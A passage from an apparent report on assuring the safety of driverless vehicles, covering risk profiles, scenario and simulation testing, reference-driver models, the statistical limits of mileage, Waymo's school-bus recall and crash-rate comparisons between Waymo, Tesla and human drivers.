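The second principle deals most directly with the semantic gap. To satisfy it, the developer writes a *risk profile*, which describes the trade-offs between risks, and then traces it into the vehicle's design. Under one profile, the developer tries to reduce every risk by the same amount, and under another, to bring every risk down to the same level. Suppose pedestrians face a risk of 6 and occupants a risk of 2, and the developer can remove 4 in total. The first profile leaves pedestrians at 4 and occupants at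 0, so pedestrians bear all the remaining risk, while the second leaves both at 2.

The developer also describes who is exposed to each risk, what causes it, and where and when the harm would occur. These details would help with hazards that an analysis of collisions is likely to miss, such as a traffic jam that delays an ambulance several streets away.

Menon and Alexander want developers to tell the public about these trade-offs so that people can give informed consent. This would help, but a pedestrian who dislikes a company's risk profile can't avoid its cars without avoiding the streets. The template requires the vehicle to comply with local legal, social and ethical norms but doesn't prescribe ethical principles, so where the norms are vague, a developer could document a preference for the vehicle's passengers and still complete it. Reflective equilibrium could help a developer choose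 the principles, and the ethics case could then show whether engineers followed them.

### Finding scenarios and arguing that they are enough

Developers get test scenarios from crash reports, recorded driving and experts' lists. They also use simulation to search for failures, letting a program adjust positions and speeds until the car nearly hits something. This finds weaknesses quickly, but the failure rate in such a search doesn't indicate how often the car would fail on the road.

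*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes how to use test results in a safety case. For each specific requirement, engineers set up test cases and compare the results with a reference to decide whether the system passed. For a general requirement, such as causing no "reasonably foreseeable and preventable" collisions, they must also argue that the scenarios cover the operational design domain (ODD).

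Engineers can rarely test every combination of conditions. At a pedestrian crossing, combining seven car speeds, five walking speeds, ten starting positions, four kinds of lighting and five arrangements of parked vehicles would take 7,000 tests. Adding four kinds of weather, five kinds of clothing and three levels of road grip would raise the total to 420,000. Engineers could run that many in a simulator but not on a test track. The tests also cover only the factors that somebody thought of, so a car could pass them all and still fail to recognise a person carrying a mattress.

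Developers can use recorded driving to estimate roughly how often a vehicle will meet a type of event that isn't in the recordings. One method, the Good–Turing estimate, uses the number of types that appear only once. If 100,000 recorded encounters with pedestrians include 50 such types, about one in 2,000 future encounters will be of a new type. A taxi that has 200 encounters with pedestrians a day would meet a new type about every ten days. Most of these would probably be harmless, but the developer would have no test results for them.

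*Operationalization* also refers to using statistics to decide which scenarios are reasonably foreseeable in a given ODD. The cut-off has to account for fleet size. If a child runs out from behind a van once in 20,000 hours of driving, 1,000 taxis that each drive 5,000 hours a year would encounter this 250 times a year, even though a developer might exclude the scenario as too rare.

#### Showing that a simulator is credible

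A pass in simulation is useful only if the real car would have behaved the same way. UN guidance on simulation covers what a simulator can do, how accurate it is, whether its data and algorithms are sound, how much skill its users need, and whether it suits the purpose. Engineers check a simulator by repeating a sample of the simulated scenarios on a test track and comparing the results.

Suppose the real car stops an average of 10 centimetres further on than the simulated one, and the difference is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 40 centimetres. A car that stops half a metre short of a pedestrian in the simulator would have about a 16% chance of hitting a real one. The developer could require a margin of at least a metre in simulation, which would reduce that chance to about 1%.

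A simulator that models braking accurately may still misrepresent sensors and other road users. Simulated pedestrians may be easier to detect than real ones in low sun, and simulated drivers may react too well or not at all. The developer therefore needs to check the sensors and other people's behaviour separately against real data, especially in near-collisions, which are hard to reproduce safely on a track.

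### Reference drivers as pass marks

Some collisions are unavoidable, so developers need a way to decide which ones count as failures. One option is to simulate a competent human driver in the same situation. If the simulated driver avoids the collision, the automated driving system should avoid it too.

UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on a motorway, uses such a model. When another vehicle starts to cut in, the model driver notices once that vehicle has moved 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to assess the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s².

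Suppose a vehicle cuts in front of a car and holds a steady speed 10 m/s slower than the car's. The gap shrinks by 11.5 metres before the model driver starts to brake, and by about another 9.5 metres before the speeds match. The model driver therefore avoids a collision if the gap was more than 21 metres at the start. If it was 18 metres, the model driver crashes, and the ADS is allowed to crash too.

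These values affect how much protection people get. If the regulators had allowed the model driver 0.5 seconds to start braking instead of 0.75, the ADS would have to avoid collisions from 18.5 metres. The model also only reacts, whereas a careful driver might have noticed that the other vehicle was catching up with a lorry and slowed down before that vehicle changed lanes.

Waymo's reference driver is called NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". It represents a driver who is sober, awake and looking in the right direction, unlike many drivers in real crashes. Its reaction time depends on how quickly evidence builds up that another road user isn't behaving as expected, so it reacts sooner to a car that suddenly pulls out than to one that creeps forward. Waymo's researchers based the timing on human responses in real crashes and near-crashes.

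In 2022 Waymo tested its software and NIEON, its model of an attentive human driver, in simulations of a small set of reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. In each crash, another road user had started the conflict. NIEON prevented 62.5% of the crashes and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%. Waymo's software prevented 75% and reduced the risk by 93%. This is good evidence that the software can respond at least as well as an attentive human in such conflicts. However, Waymo designed NIEON and ran the simulations, and the test didn't measure how often Waymo's cars start conflicts.

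### The limits of mileage

It might seem simpler to drive the vehicles until the death rate is clear. If deaths occur independently at a rate r per mile, the probability of having none in n miles is e^(−rn). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below r, this probability must be no more than 5%:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = −ln(0.05)/r ≈ 3/r.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates that self-driving vehicles would have to travel about 275 million miles without a death to show statistically that their death rate is no higher than the US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

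A fleet whose true death rate was half the human rate would probably fail this test. It could expect 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles and would have only a 22% chance of having none. After one death, the distance required rises to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within about 20% takes 96 deaths (1.96/√96 ≈ 20%), or 8.8 billion miles of driving at the human rate.

Waymo is getting close to the first of these distances. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes the company's figure of more than 220 million driverless miles by the end of March 2026. Even with no deaths, 220 million miles would be enough to show only that the death rate is below about 1.36 per 100 million miles, which is higher than the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objections that the cars drive only on mapped urban roads and that severe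 crashes are too rare to provide much data. The national rate is therefore an imperfect comparison.

Testing a car's injury rate takes far fewer miles than testing its death rate. Kalra and Paddock put the US rate at 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough. But Koopman and Widen caution that nobody yet knows how accurately less severe crashes predict deaths. A car could avoid most minor collisions and still have a rare fault that kills people.

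#### Why software changes weaken the result

The formula assumes that the death rate stays the same, but developers keep changing the software. Suppose a fleet drives 275 million miles without a death and gets a major update every 20 million miles. The miles driven with the latest version can only support the claim that its death rate is below 15 per 100 million miles, a limit about 14 times the human rate.

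An update that only changes the screen for passengers is not a reason to discard all the miles driven on earlier software. To count those miles, the developer has to argue that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, and rerunning the scenario tests can support this. The argument is easier to make for a change to one written rule than for a retrained network, which may behave differently in any situation. Mileage therefore can't replace a safety case, because the developer needs a safety case to justify counting the earlier miles.

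### What developers have published

Waymo has published its methods and some results. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) explains that the company monitors its cars to check whether they meet the metrics it based its approval on. In 2023 Waymo published a method for building a safety case, and Waymo (2025) reports that the German testing company TÜV SÜD has since audited how Waymo manages its safety cases. The auditors reviewed policies, interviewed staff and confirmed that the process met an industry guide and an international standard for assurance cases. The audit shows that Waymo has an orderly way of making and checking claims, but it doesn't establish that any particular claim is true.

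Aurora, a developer of driverless lorries, promised to complete its safety case for the route between Dallas and Houston before starting a driverless service there in 2025. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) covers driving ability, safe responses to faults, continuous improvement and resilience, with sections on safety performance indicators, cybersecurity and how the company decides to release software. Aurora's safety case framework covers the whole company and the whole life of the vehicle, from product planning to decommissioning. Aurora also applies it to test vehicles with human operators, which seems sensible after the Tempe crash. The evidence can include internal audits of whether staff follow the company's processes.

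Edge Case, an engineering firm, then spent three months reviewing Aurora's safety case. According to Truck News' *Third-party audit endorses Aurora's autonomous trucking safety case*, the firm examined the case's structure and a representative sample of its evidence, and compared them with UL 4600, ISO 26262 and other guidance. It concluded that the case was well structured, broadly in line with best practice and actively maintained.

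Motional (2026), another driverless-taxi developer, has published a safety self-assessment organised around the company, the vehicle and its operations. A self-assessment describes what a company does for safety but, unlike a safety case, need not include an argument that those measures are enough.

These publications are mostly frameworks, summaries and audit findings. They help outsiders understand how the companies reason, but outsiders would need the underlying evidence to learn, for example, how many wheelchair users were in the pedestrian tests.

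### Whether a safety case only confirms what its author believes

The people who write a safety case usually work for the company that wants to launch the vehicle, and their task is to argue that it is safe. Critics say this encourages them to collect supporting evidence and overlook contrary evidence.

In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the safety case left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. He blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. A developer whose taxis have driven millions of miles without a death could easily make the same assumption.

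The criticism is a strong warning about how people write safety cases but a weaker argument against having them. A company without one would have the same incentives, and its reasons for considering its vehicles safe would be harder to examine. Haddon-Cave could identify the unfinished work on the Nimrod because the aircraft's safety case recorded it.

#### Independent review

The usual remedy is to have outsiders review the safety case, but this helps only if they have the time, access and motivation to look for problems. The Nimrod aircraft's safety case had an independent adviser, but Haddon-Cave found that the adviser had approved the work without reading the main reports.

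The review of Aurora's case shows how hard it is to judge a safety case review from outside. Aurora's chief executive sits on Edge Case's board, although the companies say he had no part in selecting the project or influencing its findings. Reviewing only a sample of the evidence is reasonable for a large case, but it means reviewers can miss flaws. If a case contains 1,000 pieces of evidence, ten of them flawed, reviewers who examine 100 at random have about a 35% chance of missing all ten. If only one piece is flawed, they have a 90% chance of missing it. Reviewers can improve these odds by concentrating on the most important evidence, such as the tests behind the pedestrian claim.

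Comparing a safety case with published standards helps find missing documents, but it won't reveal an intention that both omit. Reviewers who use wheelchairs or drive ambulances may notice gaps that another safety engineer wouldn't.

#### Looking for counter-evidence

Developers can also look for evidence against their own claims. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby recommend recording and investigating reasons a claim might be false, which they call defeaters. For the crossing, a defeater might be that the taxi doesn't recognise people pushing bicycles. The team would then try to make the taxi fail in this way instead of running more tests with ordinary pedestrians.

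A targeted search can expose a fault in far fewer tests than random testing. If a fault appears in one scenario in 100,000, 10,000 random tests have about a 10% chance of exposing it. If engineers suspect the cause and choose scenarios in which the fault appears once in 100 tests, 300 tests have a 95% chance. But this works only if what they suspect is close to the real cause, so random tests and data from the road are still necessary.

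The search for failures also needs people who gain nothing from an early launch. A company could reward engineers for each serious failure they find, or let an outside team design tests that the developers don't see in advance. These people need authority to delay the launch, because otherwise the company can record their findings in the safety case and deploy the vehicle anyway.

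## Crash data, investigations and recalls after deployment

Even a thorough search for failures before launch misses some that appear only on public roads. Such a failure leads to a safer vehicle if someone reports it, engineers find the missing or wrong requirement, the developer changes the software, and someone checks that the change worked. Waymo went through these steps after its driverless taxis repeatedly passed stopped school buses in 2025, and the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, is still investigating whether the fix worked.

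### Why the taxis passed school buses

When a school bus in the United States stops for children, it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign on an arm, and other drivers generally have to wait until the arm retracts. According to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), an Atlanta television station aired video in September 2025 of a Waymo taxi driving around a stopped bus, and NHTSA opened an investigation in October. Austin's school district documented 19 such incidents in the first months of the school year. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the taxi was still in the road. Atlanta's schools reported six between May and 11 November, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025).

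Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The taxis have features that keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the taxis predict other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified a taxi waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the taxi drove on to clear the way.

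A driverless car should wait for children, and Cruise's stopped taxis had shown why it should also not block a fire engine. The software did not prioritize these two requirements correctly. A rulebook would rank staying stopped for a school bus above keeping out of the bus's way. The wrong priority did little harm until a change to a separate component, the prediction software, made the two requirements conflict more often.

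On 22 September, Waymo's monitoring detected the first event that the company attributes to this fault, in which a taxi slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then passed it. In October, Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. The company had updated the software in every affected taxi by 17 November. On 2 December, its Safety Board reviewed the problem, including how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, and decided to recall 3,067 vehicles. Waymo owns all the taxis and had already updated them, so the recall did not change how they drove.

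The faulty release can't explain everything. Atlanta's count starts in May, so any incident there before late August must have had another cause.

Waymo reported no collisions from the fault, so its crash statistics would have looked the same without it. But a year without collisions would be poor evidence that passing school buses illegally is safe. If each illegal pass had a 1% chance of hitting a child, there would still be a 78% chance that no child would be hit in 25 passes, the total for the two cities.

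### Checking the fix

Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, asked Waymo whether it would comply. The district's police chief, quoted in Wilkins's *Waymo’s Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses*, said Waymo disagreed with the district's risk assessment and declined. Waymo's chief safety officer said a software update had made the taxis better than human drivers around school buses, but the district recorded at least one more violation after the update.

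Waymo has accepted such restrictions for other faults. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company reported that its taxis might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. While it worked on a permanent remedy, it tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps, according to NHTSA. Waymo also restricted freeway driving when its software allowed taxis to enter closed construction zones on freeways, according to NHTSA's notice of that recall. In Austin, the company believed it already had a working fix, and a ban would have taken its taxis off the road for about eight hours each school day. But a ban limited to streets with school-bus stops would have reduced service much less while the company gathered evidence.

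#### A different cause in January

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo taxi with nobody inside passed another school bus in Austin. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026) gives preliminary findings. The taxi was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was "a school bus with active signals". The assistant answered no, and the taxi drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the taxi did. The NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause when it published these findings in March.

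In this case the vehicle's first response was correct, but a person overruled it. The November update had changed the priority between two driving requirements, so tests of that change would not have revealed the weakness in remote assistance.

Passing an active school bus is much more dangerous than waiting needlessly. If waiting has a one in a million chance of injuring someone and passing an active bus has a one in a thousand chance, the taxi should go only if it is at least 99.9% sure that the bus is inactive. One person's quick answer to a video prompt is probably not that reliable. Waymo could require a second opinion, or keep the taxi still whenever the taxi's cameras detect an extended stop arm.

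#### The recall query of November 2026

NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 on 6 November 2026, according to *NHTSA opened a recall query* in The Machine Record, a register of robot incidents. The query covers 2,895 vehicles and examines whether the remedy was adequate. NHTSA said it opened the query because "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date of 17 November 2025, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

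The fix may still have reduced how often incidents happened, even though most came after it, because the period after it was much longer. Suppose taxis passed 20 buses in the two months before the fix and 30 in the ten months after it. Most incidents would have come after the fix, but the monthly number would have fallen from ten to three. Waymo meant the taxis to stay stopped, though, so three failures a month would mean the fix was incomplete.

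Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and the police don't catch every violation. Waymo's first known event, in September 2025, didn't lead to a citation.

A better check would count how many stopped school buses the taxis encountered and how many they passed. It would include every failure to stay stopped, whether the cause was a wrong priority, a detection error or a remote assistant. As with the pedestrian-detection tests, showing a failure rate below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 encounters without a failure.

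### Safety performance indicators

Counting illegal passes would give Waymo the kind of safety performance indicator that UL 4600 calls for. A count above a limit set in advance can reveal a false assumption in the safety case long before anyone is hurt.

Suppose a fleet meets 1,000 stopped school buses each school day, and its safety case allows one illegal pass per 10,000 encounters. A software update then raises the rate to one in 500. The fleet would now average about four illegal passes every two days, compared with 0.2 at the permitted rate. At the permitted rate, four or more would occur in fewer than one in 10,000 two-day periods, so a developer who saw four could be almost certain that something had changed. If one illegal pass in 1,000 injures a child, the first injury would take an average of 500 school days, or nearly three school years.

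The following invented examples apply the same idea to other assumptions.

| Assumption in the safety case | Indicator |
| --- | --- |
| Remote assistants recognise active school buses | Share of their answers that a second reviewer finds wrong |
| Taxis slow down where parked vehicles could hide children | Speed when passing double-parked vehicles near schools |
| Following drivers can cope with the taxi's braking | Hard stops with another vehicle close behind, per 10,000 miles |
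| Stopped taxis don't delay ambulances | Seconds that emergency vehicles wait for a taxi to move |

Waymo's field monitoring served a similar purpose when it detected the event of 22 September. Even so, the company took eight weeks after that event to get new software onto every taxi, and police issued 12 citations in the meantime. An indicator is more useful if the company decides beforehand what it will do when the indicator exceeds its limit, such as avoiding certain streets until it finds the cause.

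A developer can only use indicators to monitor assumptions that it has identified. An indicator may also miss a fault in the system that it relies on for data. For example, a taxi that doesn't recognise a school bus won't record that it passed one. Data from outside the vehicle can reveal such failures. The bus in the NTSB's investigation carried cameras that film vehicles passing its stop arms, so the school district could count violations without relying on Waymo's sensors.

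### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo taxi with no safety operator on board hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), it was drop-off time, and there were other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV towards the school. Waymo reported minor injuries.

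According to Tech Brew's *The robotaxi trust problem*, Waymo claimed that its taxi braked more quickly than a human driver probably would have. This may well be true, but the comparison starts when the child appears, so it leaves out how fast a careful driver would have been going by then.

For example, suppose the speed limit is 25 mph and a child appears 10 metres ahead. A taxi that reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s² is still doing about 18 mph when it reaches the child. A human driver who takes a full second to react and approaches at the same speed hits the child at 25 mph, so the taxi looks much better. But a human with the same slow reaction who had slowed to 15 mph because of the children and parked cars would stop just in time. (These numbers are illustrative and don't describe the taxi in Santa Monica.)

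NHTSA is investigating whether the taxi exercised "appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, how Waymo intends its taxis to behave there, whether they obey posted speed limits, and what the taxi did after the impact. The NTSB opened its own investigation.

A speed limit is the highest speed the law allows in good conditions, so a driver who passes double-parked cars outside a school at the limit may still be driving carelessly. A developer could specify a lower speed near schools at certain times, or whenever children are in view. This would delay passengers slightly and might annoy drivers behind. At 15 mph instead of 25, a taxi takes about 18 seconds longer to cover two 150-metre blocks, which seems acceptable near a school at drop-off time.

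### What US crash reports capture

The Santa Monica investigation followed a crash report that federal rules required Waymo to submit. Media reports prompted the school-bus investigation, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Even a dangerous illegal pass is not a crash if it hurts nobody and damages nothing.

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes in which automation was engaged within 30 seconds of impact. At first, companies had to report almost any contact. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, examined the reports on Level 4 vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). The 1,692 records covered only 977 separate incidents, because companies file updates and two companies sometimes report the same crash. The researchers then removed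 incidents that happened off public roads, had a human driving or weren't really crashes, such as a parking gate hitting a car. This left 736 incidents.

Human drivers don't report most scratches, so Teoh and colleagues read the descriptions of all 736 automated-vehicle incidents and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered yes or maybe for only 22%. Comparing all 736 incidents with human crashes in police records would make the automated vehicles look several times worse than they are.

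In June 2025, NHTSA raised the reporting thresholds, bringing them closer to those for human drivers. This makes comparisons easier, but a fall in reports after that date may not mean that driving has become safer. Some of the minor contacts that companies no longer report might have been early warnings of a fault.

The order doesn't require companies to report their mileage. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) notes that Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator to publish its driverless miles voluntarily. Without mileage, ten crashes could come from a very safe large fleet or a dangerous small one. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) calls for improvements to the federal monitoring system, and Teoh and colleagues say that reading every description by hand will become unsustainable as fleets grow.

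### Waymo's crash rates

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. On its safety website, the company compares its number of crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. Waymo's count includes crashes that were someone else's fault. The table covers crashes in which anyone reported an injury.

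| Crash type | Human benchmark | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74% to 94% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63% to 92% |
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94% to 98% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% | 69% to 91% |
| One vehicle behind another | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36% to 58% |
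| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 90% to 99.7% |
| Secondary crash, after an earlier one | 55 | 23 | 59% | 37% to 73% |

The intervals come from a Poisson calculation on Waymo's counts and leave out uncertainty in the benchmark, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger. Waymo reports a 95% reduction in crashes with a serious injury or death, which works out to about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58.

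The human benchmark comes from police records and mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. It excludes freeways and gives more weight to the areas where the taxis drive most. Waymo also assumes that police records miss 32% of injury crashes, which raises the human rate by almost half, to 3.77 per million miles, compared with 0.67 for Waymo. Without this correction, the overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

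Waymo's researchers have published these methods in peer-reviewed papers. The latest paper the company lists, by Kusano and colleagues in 2025, covers 56.7 million miles, so the newer figures use reviewed methods but have not gone through peer review.

#### The independent comparison

Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo's driverless taxis with human drivers, counting only crashes that they judged a person would report. The taxis had 64 such crashes, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). Over nearly 50 million miles, their rate was 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*. The taxis' rate was 68% lower, or roughly 60% to 76% lower after allowing for chance. Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure.

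The study is good evidence because the researchers chose their own method and still found a large difference. But they had to rely on Waymo's mileage data and on descriptions that companies wrote. The study is a preprint, and its data end in 2024.

The results also varied between cities. AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, and a rate 4% higher than human drivers in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. Part of the gap between the two San Francisco figures must come from counting different crashes in different years, but the benchmarks differ too. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, while Waymo gives more weight to the dense districts where its taxis drive and people crash more often. Waymo's human benchmark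 for San Francisco is more than three times its benchmark for Phoenix, although its taxis crash at similar rates in both cities. The San Francisco result therefore depends heavily on whether that weighting is right.

In 31 of the 64 crashes, nobody was in the Waymo vehicle. The researchers cautioned that this reduces exposure to injury, according to Auto Service World. Taxis also drive extra miles without passengers on the way to pickups. If 40% of the miles were empty, counting only those with a passenger on board would raise Waymo's injury-crash rate from 0.67 to about 1.1 per million miles, still well below the human rate.

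#### Average drivers and careful drivers

Both comparisons use average drivers, not the careful and competent driver of the UN regulations and British law. Waymo explains that it can't calculate a crash rate for attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive attentively.

The difference could matter a great deal for some crash types. If impaired and distracted people accounted for half of the benchmark crashes but only a tenth of the miles, the remaining drivers would crash at about 56% of the average rate. Compared with those drivers, Waymo's reduction in pedestrian injury crashes would still be about 86%, but its reduction in rear-end crashes would shrink from 48% to about 6%.

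### Tesla's zero injuries

Tesla's October 2026 robotaxi safety report covers 3.1 million miles driven in Texas and Florida between 22 January and 18 October with no safety employee on board, according to Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé*. Tesla reports no injuries, no airbag deployments, and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. It estimates that over the same distance human drivers would have had 9.1 collisions that caused injuries, 4.1 that deployed airbags, and 0.52 that involved pedestrians or cyclists.

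Tesla's injury count includes only collisions in which the robotaxi made the first contact. In one excluded crash that Tesla describes, another vehicle hit an SUV and pushed it into a robotaxi waiting at a stop sign, and someone involved went to hospital. It is reasonable not to blame the robotaxi for this, but the same rule would exclude a crash in which a robotaxi braked for no reason and the car behind hit it. Waymo includes such crashes, so the two companies' injury figures are not comparable. Tesla's comparison with human drivers is fair only if its estimate for them follows the same rule.

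The report also leaves out a good deal of driving. TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* explains that the report omits the San Francisco Bay Area, where the law requires a safety driver. The report also starts after Tesla's first months in Austin, when its robotaxis had 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles, according to Fortune (2026). Those crashes are part of the service's record, though they don't contradict the report's figure of zero because they did not necessarily cause injuries.

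Even if the collisions were counted fairly, the three zeros are not equally strong evidence. If human drivers would have had 9.1 injury collisions, a fleet as safe as they are would have about a 1 in 9,000 chance of having none. The same fleet would have a 59% chance of having no injury collisions involving pedestrians or cyclists. The report therefore contains almost no evidence about whether Tesla's robotaxis are safer than human drivers for people outside vehicles.

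In the critical blog post *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026) argues from later federal reports that robotaxi crashes are rising faster than miles driven. That count includes crashes that Tesla's injury measure leaves out, so Motorhead's claim and Tesla's could both be true. TecnoAndroid also reports that NHTSA is examining complaints about Tesla vehicles speeding near schools. None of these incidents involved a collision, so they would not affect any of Tesla's three zeros.

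### Which data can reveal risk transfer

Separate crash counts for pedestrians, cyclists and people in vehicles can reveal a large transfer of risk from one group to another. Waymo's figures show no sign of such a transfer, because its vehicles had fewer injury crashes involving each group than average drivers did.

Rear-end crashes are a useful check on needless braking. They make up 48% of Waymo's injury crashes but about 17% of those in the human benchmark, because other crashes fell much more than rear-end crashes did. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's taxis ran into other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and that other vehicles ran into the taxis 40% less often. The second reduction would probably be smaller if needless braking were a serious problem for following drivers. Some needless stops may still cause crashes that a better system would avoid.

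Transfers of risk between people in the same crash are harder to detect. The federal reports give the highest injury severity in each crash but not the number of people injured at each level, so researchers can't use them to calculate separate injury rates for taxi passengers and the drivers behind them. Waymo's breakdown also doesn't separate children or wheelchair users from other pedestrians, so a rise in risk for a small group could go unnoticed in the total.

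Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out other transfers of risk. If a van swerves around a stopped taxi and hits a cyclist, Waymo does not count the crash because nothing touched the taxi. The company has a sound reason, since police records of human crashes usually omit untouched vehicles too. But these are the crashes one would expect if taxis that stop in traffic shift risk onto cyclists. The comparison also leaves out the death of a patient whose ambulance was fatally delayed by a taxi.

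City-wide statistics include these people but can rarely show that a small fleet harmed them. Suppose a city has 500 cyclist injuries a year, and taxis that drive 3% of its miles cause 50% more cyclist injuries per mile than other cars. The total would rise by about eight, but chance alone can easily change it by 40. To detect such a transfer, police would need to record vehicles that contributed to a crash without contact, and ambulance services would need to record which vehicle delayed them and for how long.
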